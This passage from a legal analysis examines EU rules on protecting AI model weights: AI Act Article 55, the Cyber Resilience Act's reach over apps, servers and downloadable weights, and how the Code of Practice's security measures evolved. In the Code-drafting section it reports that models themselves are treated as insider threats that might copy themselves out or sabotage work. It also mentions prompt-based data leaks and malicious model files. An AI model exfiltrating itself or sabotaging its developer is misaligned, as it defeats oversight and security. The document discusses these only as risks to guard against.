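| Certificate under the Cybersecurity Act (Article 42(2)) | Presumption, as far as the certificate covers the requirements | No rule |
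| Compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act (Article 42(3)) | Deemed compliance, on conditions | No rule |
| Code of practice (Article 55(2)) | Not applicable | Way to demonstrate compliance, without a presumption |
| Alternative adequate means (Article 55(2)) | Not applicable | The provider makes its case and the Commission assesses it |

### Did the legislators mean to leave certificates out?

One could argue that the legislators' silence excludes certificates for models, because they gave certificates legal effect for high-risk systems but wrote no such rule for models.

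The drafting history supports this argument. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models later in the negotiations, as *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts. The final versions of Articles 40 and 41 mention those models, so the negotiators must have updated this part of the Act to take account of them, but they didn't add the models to Article 42.

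In 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI added a third paragraph to Article 42, which recognises compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act, but again only for high-risk systems. Recital 5 of the Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), explains a new power to limit AI Act requirements where certain product laws already give equivalent protection. That power is also for high-risk systems.

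The original gap may simply have been an oversight. The negotiators were adding a new chapter to a product safety law and may not have thought about certificates for models at all. That explanation is less convincing for 2026, when one aim of the amendments was to reduce duplicate work.

Article 55(2) doesn't mention certificates, but it doesn't need to, because it puts no limit on what counts as "alternative adequate means" and so lets a provider submit whatever evidence it has. The guidelines also say that the AI Office may consider whether a provider has implemented "relevant technical standards" when assessing matters such as cybersecurity. They single out harmonised standards "in particular", which implies that other standards can count too, and ISO/IEC 27001 is an obvious candidate.

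Both arguments are largely right. The silence is good evidence that no certificate creates a presumption for a model, but a provider can still use one as evidence. Without a presumption, the provider has to explain what the auditors examined and why it is relevant to the weights, and the AI Office can ask for more.

Under the guidelines, the AI Office "may" consider whether a provider has implemented standards, and a certificate can only help to prove that it has. The European Commission has also rejected ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, as a poor fit for the Act. Its *General FAQ* says that the standard's goals and definitions don't match the quality management system that the Act requires. The Commission therefore asked for a new European standard. That decision concerned high-risk systems, but ISO/IEC 27001 could face the same objection if a provider offered it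 as full proof of compliance with Article 55.

### Overlap with other security laws

The EU's other security laws still apply alongside the AI Act. Recital 9 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) describes the Act's rules as complementary to existing EU law, including product safety law. Companies therefore have to work out how the duties fit together, and the official guidance has mostly dealt with products.

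In a set of AI Office slides, *The EU AI Act and cybersecurity* (2025), Jugel explains that a product that falls under both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act should normally go through one conformity assessment, usually the AI Act's. The slides treat security as a requirement for high-risk systems. They cover general-purpose models under transparency and risk management, and as a tool that attackers might use, but don't mention the duty to protect these models or how it relates to NIS2. Slides have to leave things out, so the omission is weak evidence of the AI Office's legal position.

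The European Parliament's industry committee commissioned a broader study, *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU Digital Legislative Framework* (PE 778.575), which Hans Graux and four co-authors completed in October 2025. According to Morgan Lewis' *EU Parliament Publishes Report on Interaction Between EU Digital Regulations* (2025), the study found that developers of AI systems face overlapping requirements under the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, with some uncertainty about how to interpret them. Companies under NIS2 also have to run overlapping risk management frameworks, and the study found this overlap especially pronounced in incident reporting and supplier management.

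Graux and his co-authors accept that many of the rules are reasonable individually, but argue that the combined burden can deter companies from using AI and delay new products. MediaLaws' *Two pillars, one ecosystem* reports that the burden is heaviest for smaller companies because they have fewer people to handle compliance. *Uncovering challenges of cybersecurity cross regulation in EU legislation*, a research paper on several of the same laws, makes a similar complaint about their differing thresholds, procedures and timescales for handling and reporting vulnerabilities.

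In the short term, the study recommends joint guidance from the authorities and mutual recognition of assessments. For example, a good data protection assessment could supply part of the fundamental rights assessment that the AI Act requires. The study then suggests light amendments to streamline overlapping duties, including security duties, and a simpler set of digital laws in the long run.

The criticism applies only partly to the security of models. A locked server room can satisfy the AI Act and NIS2 at once, but the company still has to explain it to two authorities, which may want different documents. Mutual recognition could cut that work, for instance if the AI Office accepted a NIS2 supervisor's findings about the servers that both laws cover. Article 55(2) seems flexible enough to allow this without an amendment. The AI Office would still have to ask about the machines the supervisor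 hadn't inspected and whether the protection was strong enough for a dangerous model.

The EU has so far acted mainly on the overlap between the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. In October 2025, *EU Commission to clarify AI Act interplay with cyber rules* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would prepare guidance on how the two acts fit together for connected devices. The Omnibus then added the new paragraph to Article 42.

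### The example company

The developer's current model is on the EU market, so Article 55(1)(d) applies to it now. Unlike NIS2, this duty doesn't depend on an Irish law that has yet to pass. It covers the weights on the customer-facing servers and any copies on research machines or in backups. The Act makes no exception for leased buildings, so the developer needs evidence about the landlord's doors and guards. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate from the landlord that covers the site would be a useful start.

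If the company signs the Safety and Security chapter, the AI Office will mostly check whether the company follows the chapter's measures. If it doesn't sign, the company will probably have to write a gap analysis. Its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate could support the entries on the customer-facing servers, but it would need other evidence for the research machines. A European certificate that a customer obtained for a recruitment tool built on the model wouldn't help, because it would cover only the tool.

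The company would be unwise to decide how to protect the weights based on the argument that Article 55 doesn't yet cover its unreleased model. The duty will certainly apply on the day of release, and by then it would be too late to do anything about a copy stolen the week before.

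## The Cyber Resilience Act, from December 2024: when a model becomes part of a product

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) protects buyers and users from digital products that are easy to attack, while the AI Act's security duty protects the public from what a thief could do with a stolen model. The CRA's reporting duty already applies, and most of its other duties begin in December 2027.

The CRA has no special rules for AI models. For *Certifying Ghosts*, Mayoral-Vilches (2026) searched the Act's full text and found that it mentions artificial intelligence only to refer to the AI Act. Whether a model falls under the CRA therefore depends on general definitions that lawmakers wrote with phones, toys and computer programs in mind.

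### The definitions

Under Article 3, a product with digital elements is hardware or software together with any "remote data processing solutions" it relies on. Separately sold components count too. The CRA covers such a product if people can be expected to connect it to a device or network and a company supplies it in the EU in the course of business, even for free. The manufacturer is whoever markets it under their own name.

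*Software* is the part of an electronic system "which consists of computer code". The CRA doesn't define computer code.

A *remote data processing solution* is data processing that happens away from a product and that the product needs to perform one of its functions. The term applies only if the manufacturer developed the software, or had someone develop it under the manufacturer's responsibility. The law firm CMS gives the example of a cloud service that lets people control a thermostat from an app. Legally, that service is part of the thermostat, and the manufacturer has to secure both.

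On 27 July 2026 the European Commission approved guidance on these definitions. It isn't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, but the national authorities that enforce the CRA are likely to follow it. Under the guidance, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains, software is a product only if users obtain it and run it on their own side. An app installed on a phone is therefore a product, but a web application opened only in a browser is not, unless it supports another product.

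The March draft, the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), was less clear about this because it discussed offering software for "download or remote access" as if the two were much the same. Neither version settles how the CRA and the AI Act fit together. The Commission has discussed the subject with its CRA expert group and may cover it in later guidance.

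### Weights that anyone can download

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives users a file to run on their own machines. This meets the test of where the software runs, but the file may not be software.

The draft guidance describes computer code as either machine code, which a processor executes directly, or source code, which people write in a programming language. Weights are neither, because they are numbers that a separate program combines with the user's input. Recital 17 of the CRA also refers to openly shared "software and data", which suggests that the legislators considered data different from software.

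The argument for treating weights as code is that they determine nearly all of a model's behaviour, while the program that runs them can be short and much the same from one model to the next. Recital 8 calls for technology-neutral requirements, and a law that covered the program but not the weights would miss most of what can go wrong. The draft describes only what computer code "can generally mean", which leaves some room for this view.

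Developers usually publish weights together with configuration files and the code to run them, and that package almost certainly contains software. A file of weights can also contain hidden code. According to CMS, security researchers found about 100 models on a large public repository that ran malicious code when loaded. It is uncertain whether the CRA covers a file that contains only numbers, because the regulation's wording favours leaving it out but its purpose favours including it.

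Even if weights count as software, they may fall under the CRA's lighter rules for free and open-source software. To qualify, software must have public source code and a licence that lets everyone access, use, modify and redistribute it. Some well-known "open" models don't qualify because their licences restrict who may use them or for what. The source code condition is hard to apply to any model, because "source code" could mean the code and data that the developer trained the model with, which few companies publish, or the weights themselves, since those are what people modify.

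If a release doesn't qualify, the ordinary rules apply, and a company that gave away restricted weights to promote its business could have all the duties of a manufacturer. If the release does qualify, the company's duties depend on whether it makes money from it. Charging for the software brings it fully under the CRA, and using it to sell other services can too, but offering optional paid support does not. Orrick, another law firm, reports that the final guidance also exempts free "community versions" of paid software from the full duties. For the free version, the company has only the light duties of an open-source steward, meaning an organisation that supports open-source software over the long term.

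A developer that publishes a model's weights and also sells access to the model on its own servers could fit either description. The free weights resemble a community version, but they also serve as advertising for the paid service. The CRA's lighter rules do not exclude the most capable models, whereas the AI Act's open-source exemptions do not apply to systemic-risk models.

Many current models will fall outside the main requirements anyway because they were released before those requirements apply. The Commission treats every copy of a software version as placed on the market on the date the company first offers that version. Products placed on the market before 11 December 2027 are subject to the main requirements only if they are substantially modified after that date. Weights that a developer publishes before then and leaves unchanged would therefore stay outside those requirements,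 even if people download them later.

This uncertainty has limited importance for model security because the Code's security duty ends when the provider makes the weights public. For downloadable weights, the CRA begins to apply at about the same point.

### Weights inside another company's product

If a manufacturer puts a model into a home robot, the CRA clearly applies to the robot, and the company that sells it under its own name is responsible for the whole product, including the model. The manufacturer must take reasonable care over components from other companies. Recital 34 suggests checking for a CE marking, looking at a component's history of security updates, searching vulnerability databases or running extra tests. Most of these checks suit ordinary software better than model weights, so a manufacturer using another company's model will probably have to rely mainly on testing.

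*Preparing an AI-Augmented SIEM for the EU Cyber Resilience Act* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team prepared SEUXDR, a security monitoring product that uses a language model to respond to attacks, for the CRA. They settled the product's scope and classification, registered its assets, produced evidence and mapped it to the CRA, listed the gaps, and assembled a file for auditors. The evidence covered both ordinary risks and those specific to AI. Because this was a pilot, it doesn't show whether an authority would accept the file.

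Ludvigsen (2025), in *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm*, doubts that some products of this kind can comply at all. The paper argues that language models have inherent weaknesses, including poor traceability, that conflict with EU security law when companies build security tools with them. Part of the argument relies on outdated results from 2022 and 2023 studies that found GitHub's Copilot poor at programming. The concern that attackers can trick a model into leaking data is still valid, and a manufacturer would have to address it in its risk assessment.

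The model's developer may have duties of its own if it licenses the weights to the robot's manufacturer. Under the draft guidance, a company that licenses source code to a customer is responsible for the code it wrote but not for the customer's later changes. The same would presumably apply to weights if they count as code.

If the robot instead sends requests to a model on the developer's servers, the developer is normally outside the CRA, because Recital 12 excludes cloud services designed and developed outside the manufacturer's responsibility. The technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE asked the Commission in *Towards clear guidance for remote data processing under the CRA* (2025) to make clear that cloud providers don't become manufacturers just because their customers make products. If the manufacturer commissions a custom model, however, the remote service probably counts as part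 of the robot, and the manufacturer will want contract terms that let it check the developer's security.

A company that fine-tunes a model may also take on duties, because anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a product becomes a manufacturer. Under the guidance, the test is whether a change alters the product's purpose or its security risks. Training a model to write in a company's house style would normally do neither, so CMS's view that fine-tuning is a strong sign of a substantial modification seems too broad.

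### An app that depends on the provider's servers

An app that people install is a product, so the CRA clearly applies to a chatbot app for phones or computers. Most of the app's processing happens on the provider's servers, and at least some of it is a remote data processing solution because it happens at a distance, the provider developed it, and the app can't answer a question without it. Recital 11 gives a very similar example, a mobile app that needs an interface or database its manufacturer provides as a service.

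The CRA's reach behind that interface is less certain. Recital 11 covers remote processing only as far as the product needs it and excludes measures to secure the manufacturer's networks as a whole. The draft guidance uses a banking app as an example. According to the compliance website Sorena's summary, the interface that the app connects to can be part of the product, while separate account management systems can fall outside it. The underlying hardware is also outside the product, but the manufacturer must assess the risks from it.

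An AI developer could try to use this example to argue that its model is not part of the product. It could route the app's requests through a gateway and say that the model sits behind the gateway, like the bank's account systems. That argument would be hard to defend, because people install the app to get the answers the model writes.

Whether weights are code matters less here, because the server software that uses them is clearly code and the app depends on both.

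The same model can therefore be inside or outside the CRA depending on how people reach it. The servers that answer a question are part of a product when someone asks it in the installed app, but generally not when they ask it in a browser.

### Access through an interface alone

A business that sends requests to a model through a programming interface is using a service, which the CRA doesn't normally cover. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) exclude standalone software as a service unless it meets the definition of remote data processing. Recital 12 of the CRA names NIS2 as the law for cloud services, including software as a service. This slightly strengthens the case for treating model access as a cloud service under NIS2.

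Developers often publish a small software library to help customers connect to their interface. Customers download and run it on their own machines, but it does nothing useful without the provider's servers. A literal reading of the CRA could make the library a product and the interface its remote data processing. That would be odd, because the same interface would stay out of scope for customers who wrote their own connecting code. A provider can be fairly confident that the interface alone is out of scope, but it should check what it distributes alongside it.

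### What the manufacturer has to do

Annex I sets out the essential requirements. Part I requires the product to be secure enough for the risks that the manufacturer has identified. Where relevant to those risks, the product must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on sale, come with secure default settings, keep out unauthorised users and protect the confidentiality and integrity of data. Part II sets rules for handling vulnerabilities. As Mayoral-Vilches summarises them, the manufacturer must keep a list of software components, fix vulnerabilities without delay, test regularly, disclose the flaws it has fixed and distribute updates securely.

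According to Orrick, a manufacturer can't lower the required level of security under the guidance because of cost or its own appetite for risk. NIS2 is more lenient, since it lets companies take the cost of security measures into account.

The confidentiality requirement comes closest to protecting weights. If the servers that run a model are part of an app, the weights on them are arguably data that the manufacturer has to protect. But the risk assessment is about the product and its users, and a thief could copy the weights without disrupting the app or exposing any customer's data. A manufacturer could therefore reasonably rank the theft of weights as a low risk, even though it would be one of the main risks under the AI Act.

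Manufacturers must handle vulnerabilities throughout a *support period*. This period must reflect how long people will probably use the product, and it must last at least five years unless the expected use is shorter. The law firm Lewis Silkin and cyberresilienceact.eu's guide *European Commission guidance on the CRA* describe the same rule, although Lewis Silkin calls the five years a floor rather than a default and the guide says the opposite.

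Five years is a long time to support an AI model, but the rule is manageable for an app, because a manufacturer may fix only the latest version if users can upgrade for free and without other significant costs. The provider can also replace the model on its servers. If the new model changes the app's purpose or adds risks the provider hadn't foreseen, for instance by taking actions on the user's computer, the app may count as a new product and need a new assessment. Downloaded weights are harder to support, because the developer may have to retrain the model to fix a flaw and can't make users replace their copies.

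Most manufacturers can assess their own products. Stricter procedures apply to "important" and "critical" products. A product's category depends on its core functionality, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Including an important component doesn't make the whole product important. Baby monitors and smart door locks, for example, are important products. An ordinary chatbot app doesn't seem to match any of the categories, although an assistant that mainly controls a smart home would.

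The provider will therefore usually prepare the assessment file for a chatbot app itself. The file may still be useful to the AI Office, but an independent body may not have checked it.

Mayoral-Vilches argues that any assessment at the time of sale will soon be worthless, because AI agents can now find new flaws in a product that hasn't changed. The paper cites data on 3,549 pairs of vulnerabilities and exploits, showing that the median time before attackers could exploit a flaw fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025. It proposes continuous checking by AI agents, a field in which Mayoral-Vilches's company, Alias Robotics, works. The CRA is less static than this criticism suggests, since manufacturers must keep testing and fixing products throughout the support period. But a declaration from the day of sale is weak evidence of how secure a product is a year later.

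### Why Article 12 does little for a model provider

Article 12 of the CRA covers products that are also high-risk AI systems under the AI Act, such as recruitment software that an employer installs. Such a product is deemed to meet the security requirement in Article 15 of the AI Act if the product and the manufacturer's processes meet Annex I of the CRA, and the manufacturer's declaration of conformity shows the level of protection that Article 15 requires. The manufacturer still has to meet Article 15's requirements on accuracy and robustness.

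The AI Act's assessment normally covers both laws, but Article 12(3) of the CRA requires the security of some important and critical products to be assessed under the CRA's procedure.

Taylor Wessing illustrates the rule with recruitment software on a cloud platform. The firm published that example in December 2025, before the Commission's guidance, and it now looks doubtful. If employers only use the software in a browser, it probably isn't a product under the CRA, so Article 12 wouldn't apply.

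A provider of a systemic-risk model gains little from Article 12 even when it applies, because the rule covers high-risk systems and Article 15, while the duty to protect the model is in Article 55. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that Article 15 is not about preventing theft or copying of the model.

If the provider sells a high-risk product itself, Article 12 saves it some work on that product. The provider can also show the AI Office its CRA documents as evidence of how it secures the servers involved, but the AI Office doesn't have to treat them as proof that the model is adequately protected.

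### Is the scope too broad?

Much of the criticism of the CRA's breadth comes from companies whose apps depend on large systems behind them. AFME, which represents banks and other firms in Europe's financial markets, argues that a retail banking app needs so much remote processing that the CRA in effect applies to a large part of a bank's IT, which the EU's digital resilience law for finance already covers. DIGITALEUROPE (2025) makes a similar complaint about general-purpose cloud services, which typically fall under NIS2.

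A chatbot app is a small program that relies on a very large computing system. When an AI developer publishes one, part of that system can come under product law.

The CRA's scope is wide mainly because attackers can enter a network through an unimportant product and then move on to something more valuable, so a law that covered only sensitive products would leave easy ways in. The CRA's recitals give this reason, and the Commission repeats it in its FAQs. Recital 11 says the CRA also covers remote processing because users need the whole product to be secure, whether the manufacturer processes their data on their device or on a server.

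These reasons are persuasive for servers that handle users' data, and the limits in the guidance address part of the criticism. According to Orrick, the Commission excludes a manufacturer's internal systems, such as those for keeping personnel records, building and testing software, and distributing security updates. Banks and AI developers will still have to decide which of their systems are internal and which are part of the product, which could take a lot of work if they didn't design those systems with that distinction in mind.

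### The example company's app

The US developer's desktop and phone app is a product under the CRA, regardless of where the company is based. The company is the manufacturer and can probably do its own assessment of the app. If it keeps adding major features, the main requirements will apply to the app soon after December 2027, even though the first version came out earlier.

| Part of the company's systems | Does the CRA apply? | Reason |
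|---|---|---|
| Servers for the app's logins, messages and saved conversations | Yes | The app needs them to work |
| Servers that run the current model for the app | Probably | They produce the app's answers |
| Interface for business customers | Probably not | It is a remote service, unless a downloadable library brings it in |
| Research machines and the unreleased model | No | The app works without them |
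| Backup copies of the weights | Probably not | The app doesn't use them in normal operation |
| The leased building and its hardware | No, but the company must assess the risks | The draft guidance leaves hardware outside the product |

If the company runs the model for the app and for business customers on the same machines, its CRA work will protect both services. It should also be able to reuse much of the evidence from its ISO/IEC 27001 audit, because the certificate covers the customer-facing service.

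The company doesn't have to extend any of this work to the research machines. The closest comparison in the guidance is with systems for building and testing software, which are internal even though they produce the product. When the company releases its second model through the app, the copy on the app's servers will probably come under the CRA, while the original on the research machines will stay outside it.

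## Writing the Code of Practice, 2024 to 2025: named standards give way to security objectives

Because the AI Act doesn't define "adequate" protection, the experts who wrote the Code had to decide how strong the protection should be and how a company could demonstrate it. The second and third drafts named ISO/IEC 27001, NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) in the security measures, but the final version left all three out. Whether this was a loss for companies with certificates depends on how the drafts used those names.

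### From an open question to a fixed level

The first draft of the Code came out on 14 November 2024, the second on 19 December and the third on 11 March 2025, according to the chronology in *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. The first draft dealt with safety and security in a single measure. In its feedback survey, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the AI Office asked which security standards should apply to systemic-risk models at each level of risk, and how those standards should differ from those in other fields. It limited each answer to 500 characters.

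The survey drew 354 submissions, and some respondents wanted more concrete measures. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gave security its own commitment, Commitment 12, and set a fixed level of protection, SL3. Signatories would have to protect unreleased weights, and related secrets such as new training techniques, against "highly motivated and well-resourced non-state actors", including insiders.

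SL3 is the third of five security levels in RAND's report on securing model weights. RAND defines each level by the attackers it should stop, which at SL3 are criminal gangs and insiders. The two higher levels are for attacks by states. The second draft encouraged, but did not require, companies that expected states to attack them to aim for SL4 or above.

Measure 12.1 covered basic practices such as strong passwords, phishing filters, software updates and keeping intruders out of buildings. These had to be in line with several standards:

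- ISO/IEC 27001
- NIST 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls
- SOC 2, an American type of audit report on companies that provide services
- a European harmonised standard on cybersecurity, if one became available

The practices also had to be in line with "regulations such as the NIS2 Directive and the Cyber Resilience Act". Later measures cited more US standards, sometimes including the numbers of individual controls.

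These references all added to what a signatory had to do. A company with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate would still have had to encrypt its weights, keep a register of every copy and take the other listed measures. The draft also made no exception for companies outside NIS2's scope, so an AI lab that the directive doesn't cover might, by signing, have promised the AI Office to follow it anyway.

### What industry wanted

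*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobby register, objects that the security measures were too prescriptive, especially those for stored weights. It recommends basing measures on risks and outcomes, treating more and less sensitive assets differently, and "deferring to relevant technical standards" for the details where feasible. Its examples include ISO 27001, listed first, and standards on cloud security and handling vulnerabilities. Standards would then have replaced much of the Code's own detail, rather than adding to it as they did in the second draft.

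The drafters adopted the first idea in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which turned the lists of protections into "illustrative examples" and let signatories choose how to reach SL3. They said they were responding to feedback about prescriptiveness. They also dropped numerical targets, such as protecting 100% of the copies of unreleased weights.

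They didn't adopt the second idea. Basic security practices still had to be in line with standards such as ISO/IEC 27001, as well as meet SL3. NIS2 and the CRA now counted only "to the extent applicable", which removed the problem of labs outside their scope.

The third draft was stricter than the second in some respects. It required signatories to treat their own models as possible insider threats, in case a model tried to copy itself out of the company's systems or sabotage its work. It also required companies that could reasonably foresee attacks by states to put SL4 protections in place, which the second draft had only encouraged.

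Twelve European digital associations called the third draft an encouraging but insufficient step and complained about its reporting duties, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. The German industry federation BDI made a similar complaint in *Risks to Europe's Competitiveness within the General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). But two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, reported that large technology companies had lobbied to weaken the Code and had enjoyed structural advantages from early on, according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*.

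Lobbying may well explain why the Code became more flexible, but it does not explain well why the named standards disappeared, since the paper in the lobby register called for the Code to rely on them more.

### The Security Goal

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues completed the final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, in July 2025. Under Commitment 6, signatories promise adequate cybersecurity protection for their models and the physical infrastructure "along the entire model lifecycle". The protection must keep the systemic risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release acceptable.

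Measure 6.1 replaces the stated SL3 target with a Security Goal, in which each signatory specifies the attackers its protections should withstand. The signatory must take into account its models' current and expected capabilities.

A provider's goal must cover at least "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors", because the Code's glossary makes any list that follows the word "including" a minimum. The glossary also defines the first two groups.

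*Non-state external threats* are attackers roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the target. This closely follows RAND's description of the outside attackers that SL3 should stop, with euros in place of dollars, so the Code kept most of SL3's security goal even though it dropped the label.

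*Insider threats* include senior managers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies who have joined the company, models that copy themselves, and accidental leaks.

The first definition describes attackers by their people, time and money, so the protection it requires should rise as their tools improve. A group with a million euros can do more when software finds and exploits flaws quickly, so a provider that could have kept such a group out in 2025 may no longer be able to.

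The final text is vaguer than the third draft about attacks by states. A foreign intelligence service can be an "expected threat actor", and the goal must then cover it, but the Code no longer ties that expectation to SL4. A provider that wants to avoid the expense could say it doesn't expect such an attack. This would be hard to believe for a very capable model, but the AI Office would have to challenge the provider's judgement without a fixed level to cite.

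### Objectives and default methods

Measure 6.2 requires signatories to carry out the protections in Appendix 4, which has five parts:

- **General security:** controlling access to the network, filtering phishing emails, restricting portable devices and updating software.
- **Protection of unreleased weights:** keeping a register of all copies, encrypting them and limiting physical access to data centres.
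- **Interfaces to the weights:** authorising only the people and software that need access, reviewing the interfaces for flaws and limiting how much data can leave through them.
- **Insider threats:** background checks, staff training, isolating models from other systems and checking training data for tampering.
- **Security assurance:** outside reviews, simulated attacks, rewards for people who report flaws, and a team that monitors for intruders.

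Each item pairs an objective with a method. For example, one objective is to prevent unauthorised access to weights in storage or in transit. The method is to encrypt them as appropriate, with at least 256-bit security and with the keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a chip designed to protect them. A company with unusual hardware can use another method if it achieves the same objective and the company justifies it in its Model Report. Companies can also phase in the protections as a model becomes more capable.

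In Appendix 4, "unreleased" weights must mean weights that the public can't download, because Commitment 6 applies until the weights become public. The term therefore covers both a model that customers already use through an interface and one still in the laboratory.

| | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of protection | SL3 | At least SL3 or equivalent | A Security Goal that covers at least the ten-person group and insiders |
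| Attacks by states | SL4 or above encouraged | SL4 required if the company reasonably foresees them | Part of the goal if the company expects them |
| Listed protections | Required | Examples | Required, unless an alternative achieves the same objective |
| ISO/IEC 27001 and similar standards | Basic practices must be in line with them | Basic practices must accord with them | No named standard in the security measures |
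| NIS2 and the CRA | Basic practices must be in line with them | The same, where the laws apply | Not named |
| Outside security reviews | Frequent, by an accredited third party | Regular, as necessary to reduce systemic risks | Regular, as appropriate, if the company lacks the expertise |

The final Code is more prescriptive than the third draft in one way, because its methods are now the default and a company must explain any departure from them. It is less strict about outside reviews, so a signatory with a strong security team may have no recent independent report on how well it protects its weights. Its ISO/IEC 27001 audit report could then be one of the few outside documents it can offer.

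The final text also covers secrets other than weights less fully than earlier drafts did. The second and third drafts explicitly covered "associated assets", which the third draft defined as information critical to training, such as training data, code and algorithmic insights. In the final text, Commitment 6 covers the model and its infrastructure, and most of the specific protections in Appendix 4 are for the weights. Recital 115 of the AI Act lists algorithms and data sets alongside weights, so the AI Office could expect a provider to protect more than the Code describes in detail.

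### What remains of the links to other rules

Recital (d) of the Code is the closest thing to a general rule on reusing other work, under which signatories "may be able" to rely on international standards. A company could cite it to argue that its ISO/IEC 27001 work already meets an objective in Appendix 4, but the wording is cautious and the recital doesn't specify who decides what a standard covers.

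The same recital describes the chapter as part of, and complemented by, other EU laws. NIS2 and the CRA therefore remain in place alongside the Code, but the recital does not make compliance with them a substitute for following the Code.

Standards have a more practical role in Measure 7.3, where point (3)(c) requires a signatory to explain in its Model Report how its protections meet the Security Goal, including how far they align with "relevant international standards or other relevant guidance". It gives RAND's report on model weights as an example of such guidance. Because "including" introduces a minimum, every signatory has to discuss alignment with some standard or guidance. A company can cite an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate here, but it must still explain how its protections would stop the attackers covered by its Security Goal.

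Measure 7.4 also requires the company to provide any available reports from outside security reviews under Appendix 4.5, subject to confidentiality. An ordinary certification audit may not qualify, because Appendix 4.5 is about assurance that the protections meet the Security Goal, and a certification auditor may never have seen that goal.

Commitment 7 lets a signatory refer in its Model Report to information it has already given the AI Office in other reports. This saves some repetition, but NIS2 documents normally go to a national authority, so the signatory would have to send the relevant parts to the AI Office as well.

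### Who signed, and what signing proves

By 30 July 2025, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic had committed to signing the Code, and Meta had refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. Meta must still comply with the AI Act.

The Code's first objective is to guide companies in demonstrating compliance with the Act, "while recognising that adherence to the Code does not constitute conclusive evidence" of compliance. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate is more indirect evidence. It can help show that a company followed parts of the Code, which in turn helps show that it complied with the Act.

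This caveat was already in the second and third drafts, so the drafters didn't add it when they removed the named standards.

### Why did the names disappear?

The second and third drafts came with notes explaining what had changed and why. The final chapter has none, so readers have to infer the drafters' reasons from the text.

The drafters may have deliberately refused to treat certificates as enough. In the third draft, every measure on specific protections cited at least one outside standard, and the final version dropped all those citations. They also removed standards from a measure on who is responsible for managing risk. Under the third draft, a company could satisfy that measure by following any one of four outside frameworks, including the international risk management standard ISO 31000. The measure still has a shortcut in the final Code, but only for companies that adopt the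 Code's own arrangements.

The drafters kept RAND's report as an example in Measure 7.3, so they weren't against naming documents altogether. That report is about model weights, whereas ISO/IEC 27001 is for organisations of every kind. Recital (a) of the Code also fits this reading. Under it, companies are often expected to adopt at least the "state of the art", which the glossary defines as going beyond best practice, and a general standard may not require that much.

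The other reading is that the drafters were simplifying the text, as they had been trying to do since the third draft. Removing the earlier references did not take away any special credit for certificates, because the references had given none. NIS2 and the CRA bind the companies they cover whether or not the Code mentions them. Named standards also go out of date, and the drafters wanted a Code that would last.

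The second reading is more convincing for the security measures. The drafters deleted a duty to follow the standards behind the certificates, which would be an odd way to warn companies against relying on the certificates. The change to the measure on responsibility is better evidence of a deliberate choice, because the drafters did withdraw a form of recognition there. But that measure covers how a company organises its risk management, so the change doesn't show what they thought of ISO/IEC 27001 as a security standard.

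The deletion affects any company that already has a certificate. Under the third draft, the certificate would have helped show that the company met one express requirement, that basic security practices accord with standards such as ISO/IEC 27001. The final Code has no such requirement, so the company has to show which of the objectives in Appendix 4 its certified work meets, and for which copies of the model weights.

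### When the duties end

Commitment 6 applies to a model until the public can download its weights or the company has securely deleted them. A company that takes a model off the market but keeps a backup copy must still protect that copy.

A model is also exempt if it is less capable than a model that the public can download. A thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. The test doesn't seem to apply only on the day of release, so a model could become exempt later, once the public can download a better one.

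"Inferior" is hard to apply because one model might be worse than another at most tasks but better at designing a pathogen. Under Recital (i), signatories are to interpret the Code in light of its aim of reducing systemic risks, which suggests that a dangerous strength should count even in a model that is weaker overall. The exemption is also only from the Code's commitment, and Article 55 of the AI Act has no such exception, so a provider that relaxes its security on this basis is relying on the AI Office to agree that less protection is now adequate.

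Commitment 6 also doesn't specify who must make the weights public for it to end. If a thief posts them online, the commitment seems to end for that model, just as if the company had published them itself. That makes practical sense because the weights are no longer secret, but the company would still have to report and respond to the incident.

The CRA's duties, by contrast, start when a company puts a product on the market and continue through the support period.

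| What the company does | Commitment 6 of the Code | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes a systemic-risk model and keeps it in the laboratory | Applies | Does not apply |
| Offers the model through an installed app | Continues | Applies to the app and probably to the servers that run the model for it |
| Replaces the model in the app and keeps a backup of the old one | Continues for the backup | Continues for the app, but probably doesn't cover the backup |
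| Publishes the weights for download | Ends | May begin for the weights, if they count as software |
| Securely deletes every copy | Ends | Continues for the app, if the company still supports it |

Both sets of rules can therefore apply to an app and its model. Once the weights are public, the company can reuse little from its security records. Its records of guards, encryption and staff access show how it kept the weights secret, while the CRA, if it applies, would require it to fix flaws in copies it no longer controls.

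The security commitment is the only one in the Code that ends when a signatory publishes a model's weights. Signatories must still, for example, report serious incidents and monitor the model for as long as they offer it.

### If the example company signs

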